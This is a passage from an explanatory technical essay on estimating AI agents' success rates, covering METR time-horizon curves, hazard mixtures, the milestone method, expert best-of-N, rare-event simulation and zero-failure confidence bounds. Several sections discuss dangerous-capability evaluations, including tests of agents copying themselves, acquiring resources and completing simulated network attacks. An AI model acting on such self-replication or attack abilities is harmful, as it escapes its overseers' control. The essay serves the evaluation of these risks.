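At length 4T, the exponential curve gives a success rate of 0.5⁴, or 0.06. The Weibull curve gives 0.5^2.30, or 0.20, where the exponent 2.30 is 4^0.6. For the log-logistic curve, two doublings raise the odds of failure to e^1.2, or 3.32 to 1, so the success rate is 1 / 4.32, or 0.23.

The exponential curve gives a 99% horizon of T × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, which is 0.0145T, or T/69. For the Weibull curve, 0.0145 is raised to the power 1/0.6, which gives 0.00086T, or T/1,160. On the log-logistic curve, the odds of success have to rise from 1 to 99, which takes ln 99 / 0.6, or 7.66, halvings of the task length. Since 2^7.66 is about 200, the horizon is about T/200.

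The Weibull and log-logistic curves are almost indistinguishable for tasks between a quarter of the 50% horizon and four times it, where an agent both succeeds and fails often enough to provide useful data. But their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost six. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is 10 minutes on the exponential curve, 3.6 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 37 seconds on the Weibull curve.

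Small changes in the shape parameter *k* also matter. Ord says that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. In this comparison, changing *k* from 0.6 to 0.51 would produce that ratio. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The data cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, although a falling hazard rate seems to mean this. They record only whether each run succeeded, not when the agent failed, and the one-hour and four-hour points on the curve come from different tasks.

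Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. Its half-life is always four hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, so the hazard rate is constant within each type.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Apparent chance of failing in the latest hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 29% |
| 3 hours | 59% | 2% | 31% | 21% |
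| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 17% |

The last column shows the drop in the average from the row above, as a share of that row's value. This drop shrinks from 45% to 17%, although the true chance of failing in any hour is always 16% on easy tasks and 75% on hard ones. As in the earlier twenty-step example, easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes, so the average falls at a rate closer to their low hazard rate.

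The invented mixture closely resembles the real data. A Weibull curve drawn through its one-hour and four-hour averages has a *k* of 0.59. The mixture's 50% horizon is 72 minutes and its 80% horizon is 18.5 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The mixture also shows the danger of extrapolating. The Weibull curve through its two averages predicts a 99% horizon of less than four seconds, but the true horizon is about 47 seconds.

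Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper, noting that the hazard could still be constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that for any log-logistic curve with a β of 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards produces exactly that curve. Zhao also simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and obtained a fitted Weibull *k* of 0.53.

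Zhao also shows that such a curve is compatible with a hazard that rises within every task, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. β is 1 or less exactly when the fitted 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues report 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, which meets this condition. METR's curves therefore do not show whether an agent's risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises as it works.

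The tasks differ in difficulty for agents. METR examined tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six independent runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

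### Evidence from repeated runs

Repeated runs of the same task give information that the success curve doesn't. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, two independent runs both succeed with probability *p*². Under a constant hazard, *p*² is also the agent's success rate on a task twice as long. So if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths, the average chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task should equal the average chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. In the invented mixture, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 71% of the time on easy tasks and 6% on hard ones. The average is 38%, the same as the success rate for one run of a two-hour task.

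If the hazard falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so it should complete a single two-hour task more often than it completes both of two one-hour tasks. If the hazard rises, it should complete the two-hour task less often.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no model whose results clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's original collection, comparing runs launched at different times gave evidence against both a falling and a constant hazard. In the enlarged collection, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four runs succeed. This length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the original collection and 2.4 times shorter in the enlarged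 one. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

These results don't show that agents get worse as they work, because the same results would appear if human time were only a loose guide to which tasks an agent can do. In an extreme case, each hour of work might have a 50% chance of containing something the agent can never do. The success rate across tasks would then halve with every extra hour, exactly as Ord's curve predicts, but the agent would either always succeed or always fail at any given task. Zhao's comparison would indicate a very steeply rising hazard, even though the agent doesn't change during a run.

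Running an agent again after a failure is useless if the task contains something the agent can't do. METR found that GPT-5 failed all six attempts on a third of tasks near its horizon, which suggests that such tasks are common, though six failures don't prove that a task is impossible.

The comparison also assumes that the runs are independent and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Runs launched together may share a software fault, which makes their results agree more often and makes the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs launched at different times. The second assumption cannot be checked with METR's data, because each task has only one length. Testing it requires experiments that score every step or lengthen the same task. Some of these experiments have found that errors become more frequent. Sinha and colleagues found this in their work on self-conditioning,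 and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a hazard that rises during runs.

### When longer tasks are also harder

In the invented mixture, easy and hard tasks were equally common at every length, but METR's longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or the possibility of an irreversible mistake. Longer tasks scored higher, and very few short tasks had a high score. Each extra point lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points, compared with what the task's length alone would predict.

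If hard tasks become more common as length increases, success falls faster than it would for a single type of task. An analyst who attributes the whole fall to length will then underestimate success on long but simple jobs and overestimate it on real projects that are messier than METR's tasks. None of METR's tasks scored more than 8 out of 16 for messiness, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They chose the features that make up this score partly because they expected those features to trouble current models, so the effect of messiness may be smaller for later models.

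Other difficulties do not grow with length. Suppose an agent misunderstands the instructions in 2% of tasks, whether they take a minute or a day. Its success rate can then never exceed 98%, so it has no 99% horizon. If we fit a curve that starts at 100%, we attribute these failures to length, which makes the hazard look higher at the start of a task than later.

In some domains, success falls only modestly as tasks get longer. In METR's comparison of domains, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If the hazard were constant, making a video 15 times as long would reduce the success rate from 81.7% to about 5%, apart from lucky guesses. METR suggests that a question requires about the same number of steps whether the video is long or short. It excludes a benchmark from its main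 analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

### What the data can settle

The data are good enough to reject a single exponential curve for all METR's tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fitted curve gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. An exponential curve with a half-life of 12 hours would give an 80% horizon of almost four hours. After METR's rough correction for errors in the task lengths, the 50% horizon is still six times the 80% horizon.

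The slope is much less certain because it depends heavily on a few failures on easy tasks. METR's logistic curve predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there can make the fitted curve much flatter. To test this, METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though the results were better.

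A smooth curve can also be wrong near the horizon itself. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four. The fitted curve passes between these results and gives a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. With so few tasks in each range, the sudden drop could reflect either the model or the choice of tasks.

METR tried several alternatives to its usual curve. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Correcting for errors in task lengths brought the 50% horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 closer together, at 7 hours 38 minutes with the usual curve and 6 hours 49 minutes with a Weibull curve.

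METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The enlarged collection has about 230 tasks in 80 families. Using only METR's private tasks reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the change comes from a few public eight-hour problems that involve optimising a program or model, which Opus 4.6 does especially well. In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

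The data cannot support a 99% horizon. METR estimates in the same note that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the whole collection contains. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of those 300, so a few faulty tasks could completely change the result. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, every model's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

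No task in the collection is longer than 30 hours, and by February 2026 METR described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. A strong agent fails too few of the available tasks to show how quickly its success rate would fall on longer ones. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its estimated success rate on a 40-hour task is 10% with the exponential curve, 24% with the Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6, and 26% with the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. Using METR's corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes lowers these estimates to 3%, 15% and 19%. Choosing between them would require results from tasks about 40 hours long.

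## Estimating rare success from prepared checkpoints

A fitted curve gives a poor estimate of an agent's success rate on a particular task that it almost never completes. Evaluators can measure the rate directly with full runs, but they need a great many for a precise result. With N runs and a success rate of p, the relative standard error (the typical error as a share of the true rate) is √((1 − p) / (Np)). For p = 0.001, it is about 100% after 1,000 runs and about 10% after 100,000.

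### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper way in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of their tasks tested whether an AI agent could spread by itself, for example by setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. Their **milestone method** has four steps:

1. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order.
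2. For each milestone after the first, the evaluator builds a prepared state in which the earlier milestones are complete. Phuong and colleagues took these states from a solution written by a person.
3. The agent runs several times from each starting point, and the evaluator records how often it reaches the next milestone. Phuong and colleagues used ten runs per milestone.
4. The evaluator multiplies the rates.

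The result is a product estimate because the rates come from prepared states rather than full runs. Phuong and colleagues also used a Bayesian calculation to set an upper limit on the success rate, even when no run reached a milestone.

The method is more precise because full runs rarely test the later milestones. In the earlier example, an agent passes each of three stages one time in ten. If each stage is a milestone, about 30 of 300 full runs attempt the second milestone, and only about three attempt the third. Splitting 300 runs evenly among the prepared states tests each milestone 100 times. The amount of work is similar if the evaluator stops each full run at its first failure, because a full run then attempts 1.11 milestones on average, while a run from a prepared state attempts one.

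With N runs at each milestone, the relative standard error of the product is approximately

√((1/N) × the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1) over all milestones)

Each of the three milestones in the example contributes 1/0.1 − 1 = 9, so the error is √(27/100), or about 52%. For 300 full runs with a success rate of 0.001, the error is √(999/300), or about 183%, and there is a 74% chance that none succeeds. Matching the milestone method's 52% would take about 3,700 full runs.

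*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that, if every milestone is necessary, the error from chance variation is never larger with N runs at each milestone than with N full runs. If the milestones or the prepared states are unrealistic, the estimate is also biased, and more runs make it more precise without correcting that bias.

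### Subset simulation and splitting

Engineers have a similar problem when they estimate how often a strong building would fail in an earthquake, because almost every computer simulation ends without a failure. **Subset simulation** expresses the small chance of failure as a product of larger conditional chances. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) describes the usual procedure. The engineer runs a set of simulations with random earthquakes and keeps the 10% that came closest to failure, for example those in which the building swayed furthest. The engineer then makes small random changes to these earthquakes to produce a new set, rejecting any new earthquake that moves the building less than all the kept ones did. The engineer repeats these steps until enough simulations end in failure. If this takes three rounds of selection and 40% of the last set fail, the estimate is 0.1³ ×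 0.4, or 1 in 2,500.

The saving grows as the event becomes rarer. According to Beck and Zuev's formula, subset simulation needs about 800 times fewer simulations than plain sampling for a one-in-a-million event, but only about three times fewer for a one-in-1,000 event. The milestone example needed about 12 times fewer because its runs were independent. In subset simulation, each new earthquake is a variation on an old one, so the results are correlated and provide less information.

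Kahn and Harris introduced **multilevel splitting** in 1951, and *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces subset simulation back to it. Whenever a simulation reaches an intermediate level, the computer makes several copies of it, and each copy continues from there with new random inputs. Splitting is closer than subset simulation to testing an AI agent from milestones, since an evaluator can save a run and continue it several times.

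Both techniques continue from states that the process itself reached, because the conditional success rate is an average over those states:

conditional success rate = the sum, over all states, of (how often a run that passes the milestone is in that state) × (the success rate from that state)

Copying states that the process itself reached includes each kind of state in roughly the right proportion, whereas an expert's solution supplies only one state. Suppose that half of an agent's runs that pass a milestone have left errors that make the next milestone impossible, while the other half have a 20% chance of passing it. The conditional success rate is 10%, but an evaluator who starts from an expert's clean solution may measure 20%. If this happens at the second and third milestones of the earlier example, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, four times the true rate of 0.001.

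Using the agent's own states also has a drawback, because few runs may supply them. If ten of 100 runs pass the first milestone, the evaluator can continue each of them ten times, but these 100 new runs have only ten different starting points. In the example, the result depends heavily on how many of the ten contain fatal errors, which raises the relative standard error of the second rate from 30% to 42%. If no run passes the first milestone, the evaluator can test the later milestones only from a state that someone else has prepared.

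### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with full runs on ten tasks. In one, the agent had to solve puzzles to find its way through folders of text files. In another, it had to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. The tasks had two to eight milestones, and the researchers chose them so that each part depended on the result of the previous one. They used GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for the other four, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone.

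They started each later milestone from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one. The agent kept that run's text and whatever remained of its 30-message limit. They graded the full runs both strictly, which required a correct submission at every milestone in order, and by the final answer alone.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, every milestone graded | Full runs, final answer only |
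|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Time to run to the Moon | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence scripts | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| Puzzles in folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales analysis | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci calculations | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume calculations | 56% | 58% | 91% |
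| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Average | 44% | 46% | 58% |

When every milestone counted, the milestone estimates agreed well with the full runs. Only the first task had a full-run rate outside the estimate's 97.5% interval, and that rate came from a single success. If the true rate were 0.3%, the upper end of the interval, 100 full runs would still include at least one success about 26% of the time.

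When only the final answer counted, the success rate was above the interval in seven of the ten tasks. Three of these differences are weak evidence on their own. In the Collatz task, for example, the observed rate was 76% and the upper limit was 75.3%. The other four differences, for the folder puzzles, the freon calculations, the food sales and the Secret Santa puzzle, are too large to dismiss.

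The experiment tested the method under favourable conditions. It started runs from the agent's own states, so the good agreement doesn't show that states from an expert's solution would work equally well. Nine of the ten tasks also had strict success rates of at least 20%, which full runs can measure without much difficulty. The estimate missed only on the one task where success was rare, and 100 full runs were too few to determine by how much.

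### Successful routes that the milestones exclude

The agent gave the right final answer in 79 of the 100 full runs of the folder puzzles, but only 46 of those runs passed every milestone in order. The other 33 failed the strict grading. An agent could fail this grading by skipping a submission, submitting out of order, or giving a wrong intermediate answer and later finding the right one.

Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimation to these excluded routes. A milestone estimate measures the chance of success along one prescribed route, while the true success rate includes success by any route. The estimate is therefore too low whenever another route can succeed, provided the measured rates are correct for the prescribed one. Selective grading may have had a similar effect in the API study by Wan and colleagues, where the product included subtasks that a successful run could skip.

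The error can be large even when the agent is reliable. Suppose a program has three unrelated faults, and an agent working in random order has a 90% chance of repairing each one. It repairs all three 73% of the time. If the evaluator's milestones require one particular order, only one run in six will follow it, so the milestone estimate is about 12%.

Unforeseen routes matter most when the expected route rarely works. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding by the expected route and a 1 in 100 chance by a shortcut the evaluator has not thought of, its overall chance of success is about 11 times the milestone estimate. More runs at the same milestones would not reveal the error.

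### Prepared states that are too clean

Testing only from checkpoints with correct earlier results can instead greatly overestimate performance in a full run. In the fruit-fly study by Horstmann and colleagues, Claude Code's programs scored about twice as high on the last stage when they had correct results from the earlier stages.

Even if the files are correct, the test may be too easy because a fresh run removes the agent's history. *LUMINA* (2026), a study of agents that act over many turns, notes that the history grows with each turn and makes decisions more error-prone. An agent that starts at the fourth milestone with a short summary avoids this difficulty. It may also have its full time or message limit, part of which a real run would already have used. Højmark and colleagues avoided both problems by saving the history and the number of messages left.

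An expert's state can also be harder for an agent to continue from than one the agent reached itself, because the agent has to work out what the expert did. The evaluator can measure this effect at any milestone the agent sometimes reaches unaided, by running the agent from both kinds of state. If the results differ a lot, estimates for later milestones, where only the expert's state is available, may also be unreliable.

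The errors from excluded routes and clean states can also cancel out. If starting from an expert's state doubles the measured success rate at one milestone, and half of the successful runs take a route that the milestones exclude, the estimate is correct by accident.

### Expert best-of-N

If an agent cannot pass a milestone even from a prepared state, multiplying the observed rates gives zero. Phuong and colleagues proposed **expert best-of-N** for such cases. At each step, the model generates N next actions, and the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert reads down the list and chooses the first action that seems likely to make progress, which the agent then carries out.

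The method treats a choice further down the list as more help from the expert. Choosing the action in position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of information, which converts into a success probability of

1 / (*i*(*i* + 1))

This factor is 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The evaluator multiplies the factors for all the steps. If the expert chooses the first, third and second actions in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1/144.

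The factors for all possible positions add up to 1, so they form a valid probability distribution. But the position of the first useful action is a poor measure of how often the model chooses a useful one. If every action on the list would work, the expert takes the first, and the estimate for that step is 50% instead of 100%. After 20 such steps, the estimate is less than one in a million for a task the agent always completes.

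If the actions were in random order and the list had no end, the average factors would be:

| Share of actions that make progress | Average factor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.96% |

The factor is almost right on average when useful actions are rare. The large errors come from easy steps, and most long tasks have many of them.

Højmark and colleagues explain the problem using **importance sampling**, another technique for rare events. It changes how samples are chosen so that the event happens more often, then multiplies each result by its original probability divided by its probability under the new procedure. When an expert takes the first useful action from a randomly ordered list, this ratio is the share of actions that are useful. An evaluator could estimate this share by having the expert count all the useful actions, but the expert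 would then have to read the whole list at every step.

On the same ten tasks, the expert best-of-N estimates averaged 3%, against 46% for full runs with every milestone graded. In the simplest task, the model had to submit a number, double it and submit it again, with eight milestones in all. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert method gave 0.4%, or 1/2⁸, which is the formula's result for eight first choices in a row. Højmark and colleagues used only three guided runs per task, with 16 actions at each step. They excluded guided runs that failed, which can only have raised the averages.

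Adding a trivial step to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises the expert's help by at least one bit and at least halves the estimated success rate, although the agent succeeds about as often as before. With enough of these steps, the easy task requires as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks still have different success rates, so no formula for converting the number of bits into a success rate can be right for both.

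### What evaluators have used since

Several later evaluations test parts of a dangerous or difficult task without multiplying the results. *RepliBench* uses 86 tasks to test components of an AI agent's ability to copy itself and keep running, such as obtaining resources and copying a model's files. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the tests measure these components, not the whole process. The five leading models tested succeeded on many components, but the researchers judged that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

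Other evaluations start the agent at the beginning and score how far it gets, so it has to deal with the results of its earlier actions. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best single run completed 22 steps (69%), but a human expert would need only about six hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole attack.

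If every step were equally hard and each run ended at its first failure, an average of 9.8 completed steps would imply that about 5% of runs complete all 32, but no run would complete them all if the agent were unable to do one of the later steps.

*AndroidLens* (2025) also scores milestones within full runs, here by agents operating a phone. GPT-4o examines the record of each run a few actions at a time and marks which milestones the agent has reached. Some milestones must be reached in order, while others are grouped and can be reached in any order within their group. *PaperBench*, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, has agents reproduce 20 AI research papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded parts. Such detailed scores can distinguish between agents that never finish a task.

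Full runs can also supply conditional success rates. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents play a series of puzzle levels by operating the game on screen, and the evaluator records which levels they reach and which they complete. GPT-6 Astra completed 109 of the 110 levels it reached, and GPT-6 Luna 37 of 49. Across ten models, agents never reached 64% to 80% of the levels they did not complete. The conditional success rates come from states the agents produced themselves, but a weak agent provides little data on late levels, which is the problem prepared states were meant to solve.

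When successes are rare but still observed, an evaluator can report the average cost of each one. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. On one of the company's cybersecurity tasks, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or about $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that attackers who can retry without consequences would treat both tasks as practically solved. The measure is less relevant if one failed attempt alerts the target. It also can't be calculated when every run fails, so Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before stopping.

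Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the work needed to try again depends on what a failure destroys. In the example with three milestones at 0.1 each, an agent that must start over after every failure needs about 1,110 milestone attempts on average to complete the task. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only 30. A milestone estimate of 0.001 for one uninterrupted run could therefore greatly understate what an agent can do in practice.

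Researchers have also begun to apply rare-event techniques to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of multilevel splitting on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This produced fewer estimates of zero. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a measure of closeness to a safety violation from data, because language models have no natural equivalent of how far a building sways. Both methods estimate how often a model behaves in some rare way, not how often an agent completes a long task.

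The software needed for splitting already exists for long tasks. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that saves the computer's workspace and the agent's progress notes whenever an attempt passes a milestone. New attempts continue from these saved states, and a final check tests the result against all the original requirements. The system produces examples for training agents, so it gives the agent guidance on each subtask and selects one successful path. To estimate a success rate, an evaluator would have to remove the guidance, count every failed attempt, and continue from a random sample of the states that passed.

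## How certain the whole can be after few segment trials

The milestone method calculates a whole-task success rate from as few as ten runs per milestone. Even if those runs exactly reproduce the conditions of a full run, each measured rate differs by chance from the true rate. Over many milestones, these small errors can make the estimate for the whole task almost useless.

### How errors grow over many steps

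Suppose an agent succeeds in 495 of 500 trials of a step, a rate of 0.99. The standard error of a rate *p* measured in N trials is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / N), which is 0.0045 here. If a task consists of independent steps that all have this rate, moving the rate down or up by two standard errors has these effects:

| Steps | Product estimate | Rate two standard errors lower | Rate two standard errors higher |
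|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

When n steps share one measured rate, the relative standard error of the product is about n times that of the rate, because the same error enters the calculation n times. An error of 0.45% in the rate therefore becomes 45% over 100 steps. Reducing that 45% to 10% would take about 10,000 trials.

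Two standard errors give only a rough range when the trials include five failures. For the same data, an exact 95% confidence interval for the product over 100 steps runs from 0.10 to 0.72. The estimated product is also slightly too high on average. If the true step rate is 0.99, the true product is 0.37, but estimates from repeated sets of 500 trials average about 0.40.

Testing every step separately lets the errors partly cancel. With 500 trials of each of the 100 steps, the relative standard error is 4.5%, but this takes 50,000 trials. With five trials of each step, or 500 in all, the error is 45% again. If the steps are equally reliable, the precision depends on the total number of trials, however the evaluator divides them among the steps.

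Full runs can be as efficient as separate step trials. An agent that stops at its first failure attempts an average of about 63 of the 100 steps per full run, so 500 step trials take about as much work as eight full runs. Those eight runs would give a relative standard error of about 47%, and they would reflect any dependence between the steps. Separate trials save a lot of work only when complete success is rare, as in the earlier example with three milestones.

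### Tests without a failure

If every trial succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. An evaluator can instead ask how high the failure rate could be before a perfect record became unlikely. With a failure rate of *q*, all N trials succeed with probability (1 − *q*)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N

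This approximation is called the **rule of three**, and the 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. If 100 independent steps share this rate, the lower bound on the whole task's success rate is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Three full runs without a failure would give the same bound, because they also contain 300 successful steps. The evaluator would need about 2,840 step trials without a failure to raise the bound to 0.90.

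Nuclear engineers use the same calculation for safety software. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes tests of the computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim, with 99% confidence, that the system fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies. For 99% confidence, the rule's 3 becomes ln 100, or 4.6, so 5,000 tests without a failure give an upper limit of 0.0009 on the probability of failure per emergency.

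The limit is valid only if the simulated emergencies represent the real ones, the tests are independent, and the engineers notice every failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence condition by including doubts about it in the calculation.

### Why separate confidence limits do not multiply

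Suppose instead that the 100 steps are all different and an evaluator tests each one 300 times without a failure. Each step then has a lower confidence limit of 0.99. If the steps are independent and the whole task has a true success rate of R, all 30,000 trials succeed with probability R³⁰⁰. That probability is below 5% whenever R is below 0.99, so the lower limit for the whole task is also 0.99. Multiplying the 100 step limits gives 0.37, as in the previous example, but here that is far too low because the evaluator has done the equivalent of 300 full runs instead of three.

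Multiplying 95% limits also changes the confidence level. If an evaluator calculates 95% limits for five steps from separate trials, there is a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance that all five are correct, so the product is correct at least 77% of the time. It is usually correct far more often, because an error in one limit is rarely larger than the combined margin in the other four. If the five measured rates have small, normally distributed errors with the same spread, the product is correct about 99.99% of the time.

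*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits from the rule of three compounds their pessimism in this way. Excessive caution can lead to bad decisions. For example, the database team might reject a new copying method that has succeeded in all ten trials, because its failure rate could be as high as 26%, and keep an old method known to fail 20% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends a Bayesian calculation that uses all the available information and carries the full range of uncertainty into the next calculation, instead of only a cautious limit.

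The statistician Robert Buehler (1957), in *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters*, gave a classical treatment of the problem for two small rates. His method calculates a limit for the product directly. Suppose an agent fails all ten trials at each of two milestones. The separate upper limits on its success rates are both 0.26, and multiplying them gives 6.7%. The direct calculation looks for the largest product *p*₁*p*₂ that leaves at least a 5% chance of 20 failures:

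(1 − *p*₁)¹⁰ × (1 − *p*₂)¹⁰ ≥ 0.05

The product is largest when both rates are 0.139, which gives an upper limit of 1.9%.

If the agent sometimes succeeds, the evaluator must also decide which results indicate a higher product. For example, two successes at one milestone and none at the other could rank above or below one success at each. Buehler showed that each such ranking has only one tightest set of valid limits.

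### Limits from tests of components

Bishop and Povyakalo calculate an upper limit on a whole system's probability of failure from failure-free tests of its components, without assuming that the components fail independently. Their method is useful when engineers cannot test the whole system. At Sizewell B, for example, they tested only one of the protection system's four divisions.

The method starts with every smallest group of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. The engineer adds up the tests within each group and takes the lowest total, N_min. The upper limit on the system's failure rate is then

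ln(1/α) / N_min

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, so the limit is about 3/N_min. For 3,000 tests in total, this gives:

| System of three different components | Tests of each | N_min | Upper limit on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must work | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Any two must work | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Any one must work | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

When every component must work, each one forms a group by itself, and the least-tested component sets the limit. If the database team tests each of its five steps 300 times without a failure, the limit on the whole restoration's failure rate is 1%. If it tests one step only 30 times, the limit rises to 10%, however often it tests the others. These limits allow for any dependence between failures, but not for conditions that make a step less reliable in a real run than in its tests.

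Dividing the same number of tests unequally among components can lower the limit. Suppose a system needs component A and at least one of two backups, B and C. With 1,000 tests of each component, the limit is 0.3%. With 1,500 tests of A and 750 of each backup, it falls to 0.2%, because A has 1,500 tests and the two backups together also have 1,500. *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find the best division for any arrangement of components. In one of its examples, the best plan leaves one of five components untested.

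### Showing that an agent is unlikely to succeed

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities want to show the reverse, that an agent will probably not complete a task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the agent completes the task only if it passes every milestone, just as a system with backups fails only if every component fails.

If the evaluator assumes nothing about dependence between milestones, testing them separately has no advantage over testing the whole task. Suppose an agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, these 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% for the whole task, since the agent might pass all the milestones or none. If the rates can be multiplied, the limit for one uninterrupted run is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. This lower limit depends on the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing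 each milestone never exceeds its success rate under test conditions, whatever happened earlier in the run.

The risk also grows with the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on what each failure destroys. Under **full reset**, every failure sends the agent back to the start, so it has to pass all *k* milestones in succession. With B attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, such a sequence can end at B − *k* + 1 different points. If each milestone has a success rate of *p*, the chance of completion is at most

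(B − *k* + 1) × *p*^*k*

If the agent keeps all its progress, it needs only *k* successes anywhere among the B attempts. While the risk is small, the chance is about

(B*p*)^*k* / *k*!

Doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles a small risk if the agent starts from scratch each time. If the agent keeps its progress between attempts on a task with four milestones, doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by about 16.

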